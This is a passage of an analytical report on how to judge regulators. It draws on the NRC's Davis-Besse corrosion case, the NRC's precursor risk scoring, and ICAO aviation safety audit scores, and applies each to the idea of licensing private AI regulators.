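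A regulator has good reason to send its inspectors where it already knows of problems, but a clean record is weaker evidence of safety at a plant that gets fewer inspections. Suppose one plant in ten has a hidden fault, and each inspection has a 10% chance of finding it. A plant where five inspections have found nothing still has a 6% chance of having the fault, compared with 2% for a plant where 15 inspections have found nothing. A regulator that treats the two plants as equally safe will keep sending fewer inspectors to the one it knows less about.

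Staff shortages also contributed. The post of senior project engineer responsible for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the year ending June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. But GAO doubted that more inspectors would necessarily have caught the problem. A plant produces several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention, and an inspector who thinks rust is harmless may ignore it even if he has more time.

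### The decision to delay the shutdown

In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. The NRC worried that a nozzle with such a crack might break off and shoot out of the reactor head, leaving a hole through which coolant could escape. In August it asked owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or justify waiting. FirstEnergy proposed waiting until its planned refuelling shutdown in spring 2002.

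The NRC had strong grounds to suspect a leak. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had leaking, cracked nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. But the NRC decided that it needed direct proof to enforce its rule against leakage from the pressure boundary. GAO pointed out that the NRC needed this proof to order a shutdown but could get it only by shutting down the reactor.

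NRC staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse on the grounds that the plant might be dangerous. The agency had no specific guidance for such an order, so it used its guidance on changes to a reactor's licence, which contains five safety principles. In September 2001, staff concluded that the plant met only one of them.

In late November the NRC asked FirstEnergy whether it could do anything to avoid the order. The company offered to shut down by February 16, six weeks earlier than planned, and to lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit in the meantime. It also offered to assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke off. The NRC accepted, though one official later dismissed the measures as "window dressing". Staff thought the operator would make a significant difference, but later learned that the company had given the task to someone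 with other duties.

To estimate the risk of the delay, the NRC multiplied two figures:

- The chance that a nozzle would break and cause a loss of coolant was about 1 in 50 per year.
- The chance that such a loss of coolant would damage the reactor core was about 1 in 370.

The result was an additional 54 chances in a million of core damage per year, which roughly doubled the plant's normal risk of 40 to 66 in a million. For the seven weeks of the delay, the NRC put the added risk at about 5 in a million. (Multiplying its rounded figures gives nearer 7.)

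The two agencies disagreed about which number to compare with the NRC's guidelines. Under those guidelines, the NRC generally rejects a licence change that adds 10 or more chances in a million per year. GAO compared the rate of 54 in a million with that threshold and concluded that the risk was too high. In its reply, which GAO reprinted, the NRC called 54 in a million an intermediate step and averaged the seven weeks of extra risk over the whole year. The result was 5 in a million, which is in the range where the agency may approve a change after more analysis. GAO found no evidence that NRC staff had used this figure as an annual rate before February 2004.

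The NRC was right that running a reactor in a dangerous condition for seven weeks is less risky than doing so for a year. But averaging over a year can make a very dangerous condition look acceptable if it is brief. A reactor ten times as dangerous as the NRC believed Davis-Besse to be would add only about 7 in a million to the year's chance of core damage if it ran for five days. A regulator therefore needs to limit the risk at any one time as well as the total over a year.

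A more serious flaw in the estimate was that it left out corrosion. The NRC considered cracks that ran around a nozzle and could break it off, but the coolant at Davis-Besse leaked through cracks that ran along the nozzles. In terms of the earlier equation for the catastrophe rate, the NRC had left out the type of event that was actually happening. GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, also faulted the agency for not calculating the margin of error, which they thought would probably have been large enough to make the estimate of questionable value.

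The NRC replied that it had trusted FirstEnergy's assurances that workers had cleaned the head. It added that leaks at the six similar reactors had left only dry crystals and no corrosion. The consultants thought the agency should have learned from French reactors, where leaks had already caused corrosion. NRC staff had acknowledged in a 1994 internal memo that a leak through a cracked nozzle could corrode the head. They treated this as a longer-term problem because some analyses suggested that the head would stay sound for at least six to nine years.

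Because of the delay, the reactor ran for seven more weeks with only the thin lining holding back the coolant. The delay did not cause the cavity; as the NRC pointed out, a shutdown in December would have revealed the same corrosion. GAO did not condemn the decision itself, given how little the NRC knew, but it found the process hard to defend. The NRC kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision and took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons.

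The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded that the agency had acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this, and GAO found no records that could settle the matter. If the inspector general was right, the case is discouraging for private regulation. The NRC got most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulated, but a reactor owner could not take its fees to another regulator. A private AI regulator's clients could, which would give the regulator more reason to spare them costs.

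### The dispute over earlier warning signs

The NRC set up a task force of staff who had not overseen the plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* reports that the task force found FirstEnergy had not given safety issues enough attention. The task force also found that the company, the industry and the NRC had failed to learn from problems at other reactors, and that the NRC had not used all the available information when it assessed the plant. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

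The NRC required more thorough inspections of reactor heads, trained inspectors to recognise corrosion and leaks, and reorganised how it shares lessons between plants. Many owners installed new heads made with more crack-resistant alloys. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, its largest fine ever, and the company paid another $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department. Davis-Besse restarted in March 2004, and the NRC continued extra inspections until 2009.

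These changes made another corroded head unlikely, but GAO worried about problems that nobody had thought of yet. It recommended that the NRC also monitor each plant's safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff give safety problems the attention they deserve. At Davis-Besse, managers had put off changes that would have made the head easier to inspect for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost, and had let the restart schedule decide how much boric acid workers could remove. NRC officials had discussed several possible indicators:

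- how often a problem recurs
- how quickly the plant corrects problems
- how many temporary modifications it makes
- how often staff and procedures fail

The NRC rejected the recommendation because it considered assessments of safety culture too subjective for routine ratings and thought that judging a company's organisation came too close to managing the plant. It added that it already had indirect ways to assess safety culture, such as inspections of how owners fix problems and a channel for workers to report concerns.

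GAO replied that the NRC could watch for patterns in what a company did without telling it how to organise itself. GAO also thought the indirect checks were weak. Inspectors examined in depth only three to six problems a year out of potentially thousands, and tended to choose those that already looked important. Workers at Davis-Besse reported safety concerns to the NRC only ten times from 1997 to 2001, compared with an average of 31 at other plants. A low number could mean that workers had few concerns or did not feel free to raise them.

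GAO was right that the NRC could monitor behaviour at a plant without running it. GAO's proposed indicators might well have drawn attention to Davis-Besse, where workers cleaned the same coolers 28 times without finding the source of the acid. But it is easy to choose indicators that fit a case after the fact. The NRC would have to check how often the indicators also flag plants that turn out to be sound before it could know whether they predict serious problems. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, recommended testing the indicators before deciding whether to add them to the ratings.

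In a company survey in November 2003, about 17% of staff and contractors at Davis-Besse believed that management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues. The NRC could not tell whether 17% was unusually high because it had no comparable figures from other plants. It later changed how it reviews safety culture so that it can recognise sooner when an owner no longer puts safety first.

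### Judging the plant and judging the NRC

The Davis-Besse case shows that a plant could receive only green ratings while one of its main barriers was nearly gone. A single case cannot establish how often this happened or whether the ratings predict later accidents. The NRC reported no head corrosion at the six similar reactors, so Davis-Besse may have been unusual.

The indicators were too coarse to detect the corrosion, but the NRC also had other evidence and failed to understand it. Better indicators at the plant would not have fixed the poor communication between the agency's inspectors and specialists, or the missing records of its decision to delay the shutdown.

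An authority that had judged the NRC in 2001 by its share of reactors rated green would have counted Davis-Besse as a success. If an inspector had recognised the rust and the NRC had given the plant a worse colour, the agency's score would have gone down. A private AI regulator would face the same problem if its licence depended on how many of its clients passed their assessments, because it would score highest by finding nothing wrong.

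GAO judged the NRC by comparing what the agency knew with what it did. Its investigators read inspection reports, emails, briefing slides and the draft shutdown order, and interviewed the people involved. A licensing authority could judge private regulators the same way if it required them to keep records of the warnings they received and how they responded.

But GAO already knew which plant to examine and what to look for. A photograph of rust is easy to pick out from thousands of reports once people know about the hole underneath. To judge how well a regulator handles warnings in general, an authority would have to examine a random sample of the regulator's files, including those on clients that appear to have no problems.

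## How can near misses be weighted by how close they came?

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme scores serious events at US reactors by the estimated probability that each would end in damage to the core, the part of a reactor that holds the fuel. A licensing authority could weight events by severity by adding up such scores instead of counting events. One event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster would then count as much as a thousand events with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the scores are right, the total estimates the rate of catastrophes, which a plain count cannot do.

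The idea dates from 1978, when a review committee recommended that the NRC use more data from working reactors to assess their risk. The following year, the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the NRC's inquiry also called for a systematic review of operating experience. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the agency set up the programme in response.

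### From an event report to a score

Plant owners must report certain failures and shutdowns to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory reviews these reports for the NRC and keeps those that meet at least one criterion, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system. It can also keep a report if a reviewer judges from experience that the event could have led to core damage. This screening removes about 85% of reports.

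An NRC analyst examines the rest. A rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show that an event was minor. For the others, the analyst uses a computer model of that particular plant, which contains the ways an accident could develop and the probability that each important pump, valve, generator or operator action fails. The detailed analysis has four main steps:

1. The analyst works out what happened and which equipment was unavailable.
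2. The analyst changes the model to match. Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of 1, while everything else keeps its ordinary probability, even if it worked on the day.
3. The model gives the probability of core damage, first without any repairs by the crew and then with the repairs that the crew could realistically have made.
4. The analyst varies the most uncertain assumptions, and a second analyst checks the work. If the event counts as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

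When something has disturbed the reactor, such as a power cut or an emergency shutdown, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the nuclear version of the conditional probability of catastrophe. When equipment was broken but nothing disturbed the reactor, the analyst instead calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

### A worked example with invented numbers

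Suppose a reactor loses grid power. It has two emergency generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core without electricity. If that fails too, the crew has a short time to restore power. In this simplified plant, each generator has a 4% chance of failing, the steam pump has a 5% chance, and the crew has a 10% chance of not restoring power in time. The chance that a power cut leads to core damage is therefore 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 8 in a million.

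One day the power fails and generator A does not start, but generator B does, and the core stays cool. The analyst sets A's failure probability to 1 and leaves B's at 4%, because B might have failed as well. The event tree, a diagram of the possible sequences, now has four branches:

| Generator B | Steam pump | Power restored in time | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.96 |
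| Fails | Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038 |
| Fails | Fails | Yes | Safe | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0018 |
| Fails | Fails | No | Core damage | 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0002 |

The event scores 200 in a million, 25 times as much as a power cut with both generators available.

Now suppose that the grid never failed, but a test reveals that generator A had been broken for three months. If the plant loses grid power about once every 25 years, the chance of a power cut in those three months was about 1%. The fault's score is this chance multiplied by the extra danger that the fault added:

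0.01 × (0.0002 − 0.000008) ≈ 1.9 in a million

If the plant had found the fault after one month, the score would have been about 0.6 in a million. The score therefore depends on how often the owner tests the equipment as well as how reliable it is.

### Ten precursors in 2024

The NRC counts a degraded condition as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. The same minimum applies to an initiating event, such as a power cut, but many plants have a higher threshold, where the event must carry at least as high a probability of core damage as a standard accident in which the reactor permanently loses its normal means of removing heat. The NRC uses this rule to exclude routine emergency shutdowns. It calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 and "significant" at 1 in 1,000.

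Plant owners filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). The programme analysed 24 of them and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a faulty generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, for which the owner had filed no report.

Six of the ten precursors involved emergency generator faults that had lasted three months or more. One broken generator at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania accounted for two of the six, because it affected both of the plant's reactors. Counting it twice makes sense as a measure of risk, since either core could have been damaged, but the two precursors are not independent evidence of how well the owner maintains its generators.

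For eight of the ten, the programme relied on inspection findings. If inspectors have already rated a fault and no other failure overlapped with it, the programme normally uses their colour rating instead of calculating a new score. A white finding, for instance, means an added risk of between 1 and 10 in a million. This saves work, but many of the resulting weights are ranges.

The different thresholds can also distort a count. In March 2024 a transformer at Waterford caught fire and cut off part of the plant's outside power. The event scored 6 in a million but did not count as a precursor, because Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million. A power loss at South Texas in July scored 4 in a million and did count. A plant whose design makes the standard accident more dangerous can therefore have a worse event than another plant without it being counted. This matters much less for a weighted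 index, because events this small barely change the total.

### Two events outweigh the other 72

The programme found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk in the NRC's index.

The index therefore has much less statistical power than 74 events would suggest. Suppose the two large events have equal weights and the 72 small ones do too. The effective number of events, meaning the number of equally weighted events that would give an equally precise total, is:

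1 / (2 × 0.325² + 72 × (0.35/72)²) ≈ 4.7

A decade of records from the whole country therefore gives about as much information as five events. Even if every score is exactly right, the index has a standard error of about 46%, compared with about 12% for a count of 74.

If five private regulators had divided the reactors equally and their clients were equally safe, each regulator would have had about 7% of the total risk from the small events. If the two large events had then happened to clients of different regulators, those two regulators would each have had 39.5% of the total, nearly six times as much as each of the others. An authority that ranked regulators by the index would have punished those two for bad luck.

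Weighting removes the incentive to concentrate on trivial events but brings back much of the delay that precursor counts were supposed to avoid. Small events still provide evidence about reliability, such as how often generators fail, and the NRC uses the programme to improve its plant models. An authority could use many minor failures to estimate how often each barrier fails, then calculate the probability that all the barriers fail together. The result would depend less on one or two dramatic events but more on the model.

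### Does a flat trend show that oversight works?

Neither the precursors as a whole nor any subgroup increased significantly from 2015 to 2024. In the annual report, Hunter concludes that owners' efforts to manage risk are effective and that NRC oversight programmes "remain effective".

For all precursors, the test gave a p-value of 0.6, which means that chance alone would often produce a trend this large. But the test can miss a large increase because there were so few events, an average of 7.4 independent precursors a year. A steady rise that doubled the rate between 2015 and 2024 would be statistically significant only about half the time, and the rate would have to almost triple to raise that to 80%. The index is even noisier, and its p-value was 0.7.

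The programme recorded 16 precursors involving emergency generator failures from 2022 to 2024, equal to the highest three-year total in its history. Hunter reports the increase, but it appears in the results as "no trend" because the p-value over the decade was 0.2. The only significant change among the nine groups was a fall at boiling-water reactors, one of the two main types (p = 0.05), and one such result in nine tests could easily be luck.

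Even if the risk really was flat, oversight might not be the reason. Plant owners might have maintained safety without the NRC, or better equipment might have made up for weaker inspections. A flat trend also doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable.

The number of precursors also depends partly on the NRC's own inspectors, whose findings produced 51% of the precursors over the decade. As with the colour ratings, weaker inspection could therefore make the record look better. The programme is partly protected against this because it also analyses events in which nobody broke a rule. A generator failure at Sequoyah in Tennessee in 2023 first led to a preliminary inspection finding, but the NRC later decided that no shortcoming by the owner had caused it. The programme still scored the failure, at 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other. Including such failures makes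 the programme a better measure of risk, but the authority would still have to decide whether to hold a regulator responsible for a failure it could not have prevented.

A longer comparison supports the NRC better. Forester's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* describes a retrospective study that found 109 precursors at 51 reactors in 1982 and 1983. The annual average has since fallen from about 55 to about 7. Changes in the models and thresholds may explain some of this, but a fall of that size is much harder to attribute to luck than a flat trend over ten years.

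### Precursors as the NRC's own target

The NRC also reports to Congress on the most serious precursors as a measure of its own performance. Its Safety Performance Goal 4 is to prevent precursors and losses of safety margin that are "of high safety significance". Events scoring 1 in 1,000 or more are an input to this goal, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. The government therefore already has a regulator that includes near misses, weighted by how close they came, in its own results.

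The NRC's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* says the outcomes in the agency's safety and security indicators should be at "either zero or very low levels". The agency expected to report that it had met its strategic goals that year. The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list is Davis-Besse in 2002, and none of the ten precursors in 2024 came near the threshold for significance. The NRC also includes significant precursors in a separate annual report to Congress on abnormal occurrences, and it found no event at a commercial nuclear plant that met the criteria for the fiscal 2025 edition.

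A yearly target of zero significant precursors is easy to meet by luck. The NRC's list contains four from 1987 to 2002, or one every four years. At that rate, 78% of years would have none. But the list also contains none from 2003 to 2024, and the chance of that at the same rate is only 0.4%. This is good evidence that such events became rarer, unless the NRC's scoring became more lenient.

A private regulator with a fifth of the reactors would have a 61% chance of a perfect record over ten years even at the old rate. A lower threshold would give the authority more events to work with but put more weight on events less likely to end in disaster.

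The NRC also scores the events used to judge whether it meets its own goal. Its research office runs the programme, and in 1998 its commissioners insisted that this work stay independent of licensing decisions. That gives some protection, but the scorers still work for the agency whose performance they are helping to measure. An authority that licenses private regulators could avoid this conflict by scoring events itself, although it would need its own experts and detailed models of the regulators' clients.

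### The 1982 estimate

The programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), used precursors to estimate how often reactors would suffer severe core damage. It reviewed reports from US reactors between 1969 and 1979 and identified 52 significant events. The NRC (1982) told its licensing boards, which decide disputes over reactor licences, that the resulting estimate was 1.7 to 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. At those rates, a fleet of 95 reactors would have a severe accident every two to six years.

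Three events were major contributors to the estimate:

- the accident at Three Mile Island
- a fire among the electrical cables at Browns Ferry in Alabama
- a loss of power to instruments at Rancho Seco in California

The problem that affects the modern index was therefore present from the start. The estimate was also partly a record of a past accident, not purely a forecast from near misses, because Three Mile Island suffered core damage.

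The report was controversial because its estimate was so high, according to NRC (1983). The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations produced the largest review, using a team that included plant owners' staff and private consultants. The next study in the series covered 1980 and 1981 and used a method revised in response to comments on the first.

No US commercial reactor has suffered severe core damage since 1979, in more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation. Even the lower estimate implies about seven accidents in that time, with about a 0.1% chance of none. The 1982 figure was clearly too high as a forecast for the following decades. It might still have been reasonable for the 1970s, because owners and the NRC made many changes after Three Mile Island, but the single accident in the decade of the data is too little evidence to tell.

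### Scoring Davis-Besse afterwards

The programme is more useful for showing how separate faults combine. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimated that the added chance of core damage at Davis-Besse was 6 in 1,000 for the year before workers found the hole in the reactor head. That was more than 100 times the added annual risk of 54 in a million that the NRC had calculated when it let the reactor keep running.

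The later analysis included corrosion, which the earlier estimate had left out, and two faults that the plant's owner identified several months after the hole was found. If the head had burst, pumps would eventually have had to draw the escaped water from a pit called the sump and return it to the reactor. But loose paint and insulation could have blocked the sump's screen, and even small amounts of debris in the water could have destroyed the high-pressure pumps.

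The most likely route to core damage began with a large hole in the head. The NRC's main inputs were:

- a 3% chance of a large leak during the year
- a 20% chance that debris would then block the sump
- an 80% chance that the pumps could not keep working despite the blockage

Multiplying these gives 4.8 in 1,000, about four-fifths of the total score. In the standard model, the chance of an unrecoverable sump failure was only 5 in 100,000, so the same route would have added 1.5 in a million, about 3,200 times less.

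The Reactor Oversight Process rated the three problems separately: red for the head, yellow for the sump and white for the pumps. None of these ratings measured the danger of the head bursting at a plant whose backup cooling might also fail. The precursor programme can assess the combined danger of such problems, which a count of violations or a set of colour ratings cannot do.

However, the score is very uncertain. It ranged from a few chances in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10 under other plausible assumptions about the sump. The NRC could not calculate a proper margin of error, so it showed how the result changed with different assumptions. Davis-Besse was rated as a serious event under all of them, but an index that added up such scores could change severalfold depending on which assumption the analyst chose.

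The final score also came almost three years after the discovery. Before workers found the hole, the programme had nothing to score, even though the reactor was already in danger.

### Omissions, double counting and hindsight

A plant model can give too low a score if it leaves out a way an accident could happen. According to the NRC's 2024 description, most of its models do not include fires or floods that start inside the plant, although the Browns Ferry fire was one of the largest contributors to the 1982 estimate. Analysts try to judge these risks separately, often without calculating a number. The NRC added earthquakes to all its models by the end of 2017 and began to consider high winds in 2020. These changes make the scores more complete but harder to compare from year to year.

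Scores can also be too high because the models leave out ways to prevent an accident. In a letter to a plant owner, the NRC acknowledged that its basic models did not include some backup equipment and repairs, and asked the owner to point out mistakes. This review can correct errors, but it will probably correct more errors that raise the score than errors that lower it. An owner has a strong reason to mention a backup pump that the analyst missed, and much less reason to mention an extra way for the pump to fail.

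Analysts can also miss overlapping faults. They search a plant's other reports for equipment that was broken at the same time, normally going back no more than a year. But owners usually do not have to report the failure of one part of a system if another part could do the same job. The NRC also finishes its analyses much faster than it used to, so it may finish one before a report of an overlapping fault arrives. It does not redo the finished analysis, although it looks for the overlap again if the later report also describes a potential precursor. Inspection reports and conversations with regional staff help fill the gaps.

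Counting the same risk twice would overstate it. A plant model already includes the chance that a generator is out of service for maintenance, so an analyst who enters a specific maintenance period has to remove that general allowance. When a reactor shuts down while equipment is broken, the NRC scores the shutdown and the fault separately, then uses the higher score instead of adding them.

Hindsight can make an event seem harmless because the core survived, or make an accident seem almost inevitable because we know what went wrong. The method partly corrects for the first error by assuming that equipment that worked could have failed with its usual probability. For Davis-Besse, analysts used experts' judgments to estimate how large the hole in the reactor vessel's head had been a year earlier, then simulated how it might have grown. The head burst in some simulations, although the real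 one had held.

Old events are harder to reconstruct. When the NRC asked plant owners to review its analyses of events from 1982 and 1983, it acknowledged that they might remember little after 13 or 14 years and that many plants had changed considerably. An authority that wants to use precursor scores in licensing decisions needs to collect evidence soon after each event and record which version of the model produced each score. It can then rescore old events when the model improves, so that a regulator's record doesn't get better or worse just because the method changed.

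## Do aviation audit scores identify good national regulators?

The NRC's ratings and precursor scores describe plants and events, so they measure the regulator only indirectly. Aviation has a direct measure of regulators. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international rules for flying, audits how well each member country's government supervises its airlines, airports, pilots and air traffic controllers. A country's effective implementation score is the percentage of applicable audit questions on which ICAO finds its safety oversight satisfactory.

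Like ICAO, a licensing authority for AI would have to judge regulators rather than the companies they regulate.

### Eight elements and 790 questions

ICAO launched the audits in 1999 and adopted its current system, which combines full audits with smaller checks, in 2013. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* (2025) divides a national regulator's work into eight "critical elements":

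1. aviation law
2. detailed operating regulations
3. an aviation authority with clear duties, enough staff and enough money
4. qualified technical staff
5. technical guidance, tools and safety information
6. licensing and certification
7. surveillance of licence holders
8. resolution of safety problems, including by enforcement

The first five are what a regulator needs before it can supervise anyone, and the last three, which ICAO calls "implementation", are the supervision.

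ICAO also divides the work by subject into eight audit areas: legislation, organisation, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation and aerodromes. Every audit question, which ICAO calls a protocol question, belongs to one element and one area. For example, a question in the surveillance element and the aerodromes area might be whether the regulator has a working programme for inspecting airports.

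The 2020 edition, which ICAO used for audits from 2022 to 2024, contains 790 questions. Auditors mark each one satisfactory or not satisfactory, and a country fails a question if ICAO cannot get enough evidence that it complies. Some questions don't apply everywhere, such as those on aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes no aircraft. The score is:

effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

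A country that satisfies 490 of 700 applicable questions therefore scores 70%.

ICAO classes the audit score as "Predictive or Leading" in its catalogue of indicators, on the grounds that complying with international standards is important. It acknowledges that the audit covers only a sample of those standards. ICAO had more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 2018.

### Paperwork can make up for missing inspections

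All questions count equally, so a country can lose points for not inspecting its airlines and win them back with well-drafted regulations. Suppose two countries each have 200 applicable questions, 140 on laws, staff and guidance and 60 on implementation:

| | Laws, staff and guidance | Implementation | Overall score | Implementation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 130 of 140 | 20 of 60 | 75% | 33% |
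| Country B | 95 of 140 | 55 of 60 | 75% | 92% |

Two countries can get the same overall audit score even if one has excellent rules that it seldom enforces and the other has gaps in its rules but a regulator that inspects airlines and makes them fix problems.

ICAO calculates two other scores that help with this. One, the implementation score, uses only the questions on licensing, surveillance and resolving safety problems. The other uses only priority questions, which ICAO considers especially important to flight safety. ICAO tells countries with a low priority score to fix the deficiencies urgently.

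Both scores still add up answers to questions that depend on one another. An inspection prevents an accident only if the inspector finds the fault and the airline then corrects it. A regulator that passed every question on surveillance and failed every question on resolving problems could get half marks for those two elements, even though the faults it found would remain uncorrected.

The contrast between Countries A and B is exaggerated, but the regional results show a milder one. Countries in West and Central Africa averaged 82.63% for aviation law in 2024, above the world average of 78.3%. For resolving safety problems, they averaged 35.68%, compared with 57.1% worldwide.

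### What improved between 2014 and 2024

The average score rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024, across the 159 countries for which ICAO has data under the current system. The elements improved by very different amounts:

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Authority and its functions | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
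| Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

Scores on the first five elements rose by an average of 9.6 points, and scores on the three implementation elements by 3.7. Countries may have started with the elements that have to come first, since a regulator cannot inspect aircraft before it has trained inspectors. But a decade is a long time for inspections to lag behind, and we would expect the same pattern if governments had raised their scores in the easiest way available.

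Some governments seem to write rules with the audit in mind. ICAO found that national guidance on air navigation often mirrors the audit's protocol questions and leaves inspectors unsure what to verify or how. A private AI regulator that knew the authority's questions in advance could similarly write a manual that answered them all but was of little use to its own staff.

The detailed findings are more informative than the averages. About 45% of countries have not fully set up a surveillance programme for their airlines, and around 60% lack a formal one for airports. About 40% have no working procedure for escalating penalties against airlines that fail to correct faults. ICAO regards staff shortages as the main obstacle to effective oversight. Industry pays better, and 45% of countries do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified people. Private AI regulators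 would have to compete for staff with AI developers, so a licensing authority might reasonably check staffing as well as results.

ICAO also lets countries delegate safety work to regional organisations, trade associations and other bodies, but holds the countries responsible for the results. It expects each national regulator to keep enough staff to deal with these bodies and understand the information they provide. ICAO lists weak surveillance of delegated work as a common problem in airworthiness. A government that licenses private AI regulators would be delegating far more, and would need its own experts to deal with those regulators and understand their information.

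### Why do scores jump between audits?

ICAO compared 89 pairs of successive audits of the same country from 2014 to 2024. The score rose in 50 of them, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34. Twenty-one of the falls were of 15 points or more. The average change was a gain of 4.94 points, but a typical score moved 18 points up or down.

ICAO interprets the average gain as evidence that its audits improve oversight. But such large changes raise the question of whether the scores reflect changes in the regulator. If a score moved 18 points for reasons unrelated to the regulator, a licensing authority could not rely on it.

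Isolated mistakes by auditors cannot explain swings this large. If a country had 700 applicable questions and an independent 69% chance of passing each one at each of two audits, the difference between its two scores would have a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, because errors on hundreds of questions mostly cancel out.

Errors that affect many questions at once can distort scores more. Suppose a different auditor handles each of the eight areas, and differences in auditors' strictness give each area's score a standard deviation of 10 points. If the areas count equally, the difference in overall score between two audits would have a standard deviation of 5 points. That could explain many of the smaller changes, but it is very unlikely to explain a fall of 20 points. Such a fall would need either a real decline or something that affected the whole audit, such as a team that was stricter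 throughout.

ICAO also revises the audit questions from time to time. It recalculates countries' scores whenever it does so, and the effect differs by country. A score can therefore rise or fall even if the regulator has done nothing. The 2024 edition of the questions, which applies to audits starting after July 1, 2025, makes comparisons harder still because it adds questions on how countries manage safety.

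Scores also tend to rise between full audits because some checks cover only part of the regulator's work. After an audit, ICAO may send a validation mission to see whether a country has corrected the problems. The mission can turn failed questions into passes, but it does not generally check whether the country would still pass the questions it passed before. A later full audit can therefore bring the score down again.

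Nigeria, for example, scored 70.12% in its 2023 audit and 91.45% after a validation mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Its share of failed questions fell by more than two-thirds. This may well reflect a great deal of real work, but the two examinations were not equally thorough.

Governments also have reasons beyond safety to care about their audit scores. African Pilot (2026) linked South Africa's latest result to the confidence of airlines, investors and passengers. The country scored 91.23% in its last full audit, in 2023. Deneys, a South African law firm, puts it first in Africa and eighth in the world after a validation mission produced a preliminary score of 95.12%. The gain of about four points would amount to 27 answers out of 700, so rankings near the top can depend on a few dozen judgments.

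The 89 cases are not a random sample either. ICAO chooses which countries to visit based partly on their earlier results, their volume of air traffic and their progress in fixing problems. Countries can ask for a visit or a delay, and ICAO postponed ten activities at their request from 2022 to 2024. It also publishes its plans in advance, which gives governments time to prepare.

Audits are also infrequent. ICAO lists 36 in those three years, not counting six that focused on particular areas. At that pace, auditing all 193 member countries once would take about 16 years. A country may therefore keep a high score after its regulator's best inspectors have left.

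A licensing authority could measure the noise in audit scores directly by sending two teams to audit the same private regulator separately in the same month. If their scores differed by ten points, the authority would know not to revoke a licence over an eight-point fall. This would double the cost of those audits, but the authority would need to do it for only a few regulators.

### Do countries with higher scores have fewer fatal accidents?

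ICAO has claimed for nearly twenty years that its audit results are linked to accident rates. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported an ICAO analysis in which regions with weaker licensing, surveillance and resolution of safety problems had higher accident rates. Werfelman (2012), in *Monitoring Safety*, quotes a later ICAO report that calls oversight capability a "proactive indicator of safety performance" and says that scores correlate with accident rates.

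Regional averages are weak evidence that audit scores identify good national regulators. With only six or seven regions, even a correlation of 0.7 would not be statistically significant. Regions with better oversight might also have newer aircraft and better airports. A regional correlation also doesn't show whether the higher-scoring countries within a region are safer than their neighbours.

The result can also depend on which accidents one counts. Of the regions in Werfelman's article, Asia had the lowest accident rate in 2010, at 3.1 per million departures, while Europe had 3.3. But nine of Asia's 24 accidents were fatal, compared with two of Europe's 24, so Asia had about 1.2 fatal accidents per million departures and Europe about 0.3. An audit score that perfectly predicted overall accident rates would have ranked the two regions in the wrong order for fatal accidents.

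Comparisons between individual countries are more useful. *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) used a negative binomial regression and found that countries' compliance with ICAO standards was related to fatalities in commercial aviation. Fatality rates were also related to countries' GDP and population. Spence's earlier thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (2013), found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, and that this result was statistically significant regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation.

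A negative binomial regression suits this kind of data because deaths in air crashes come in clusters. A country may have no deaths for nine years and 200 in the tenth, which is far more variation than the Poisson distribution allows. In simplified form, such a model might be:

log(expected deaths) = a + b × compliance + c × GDP + d × population

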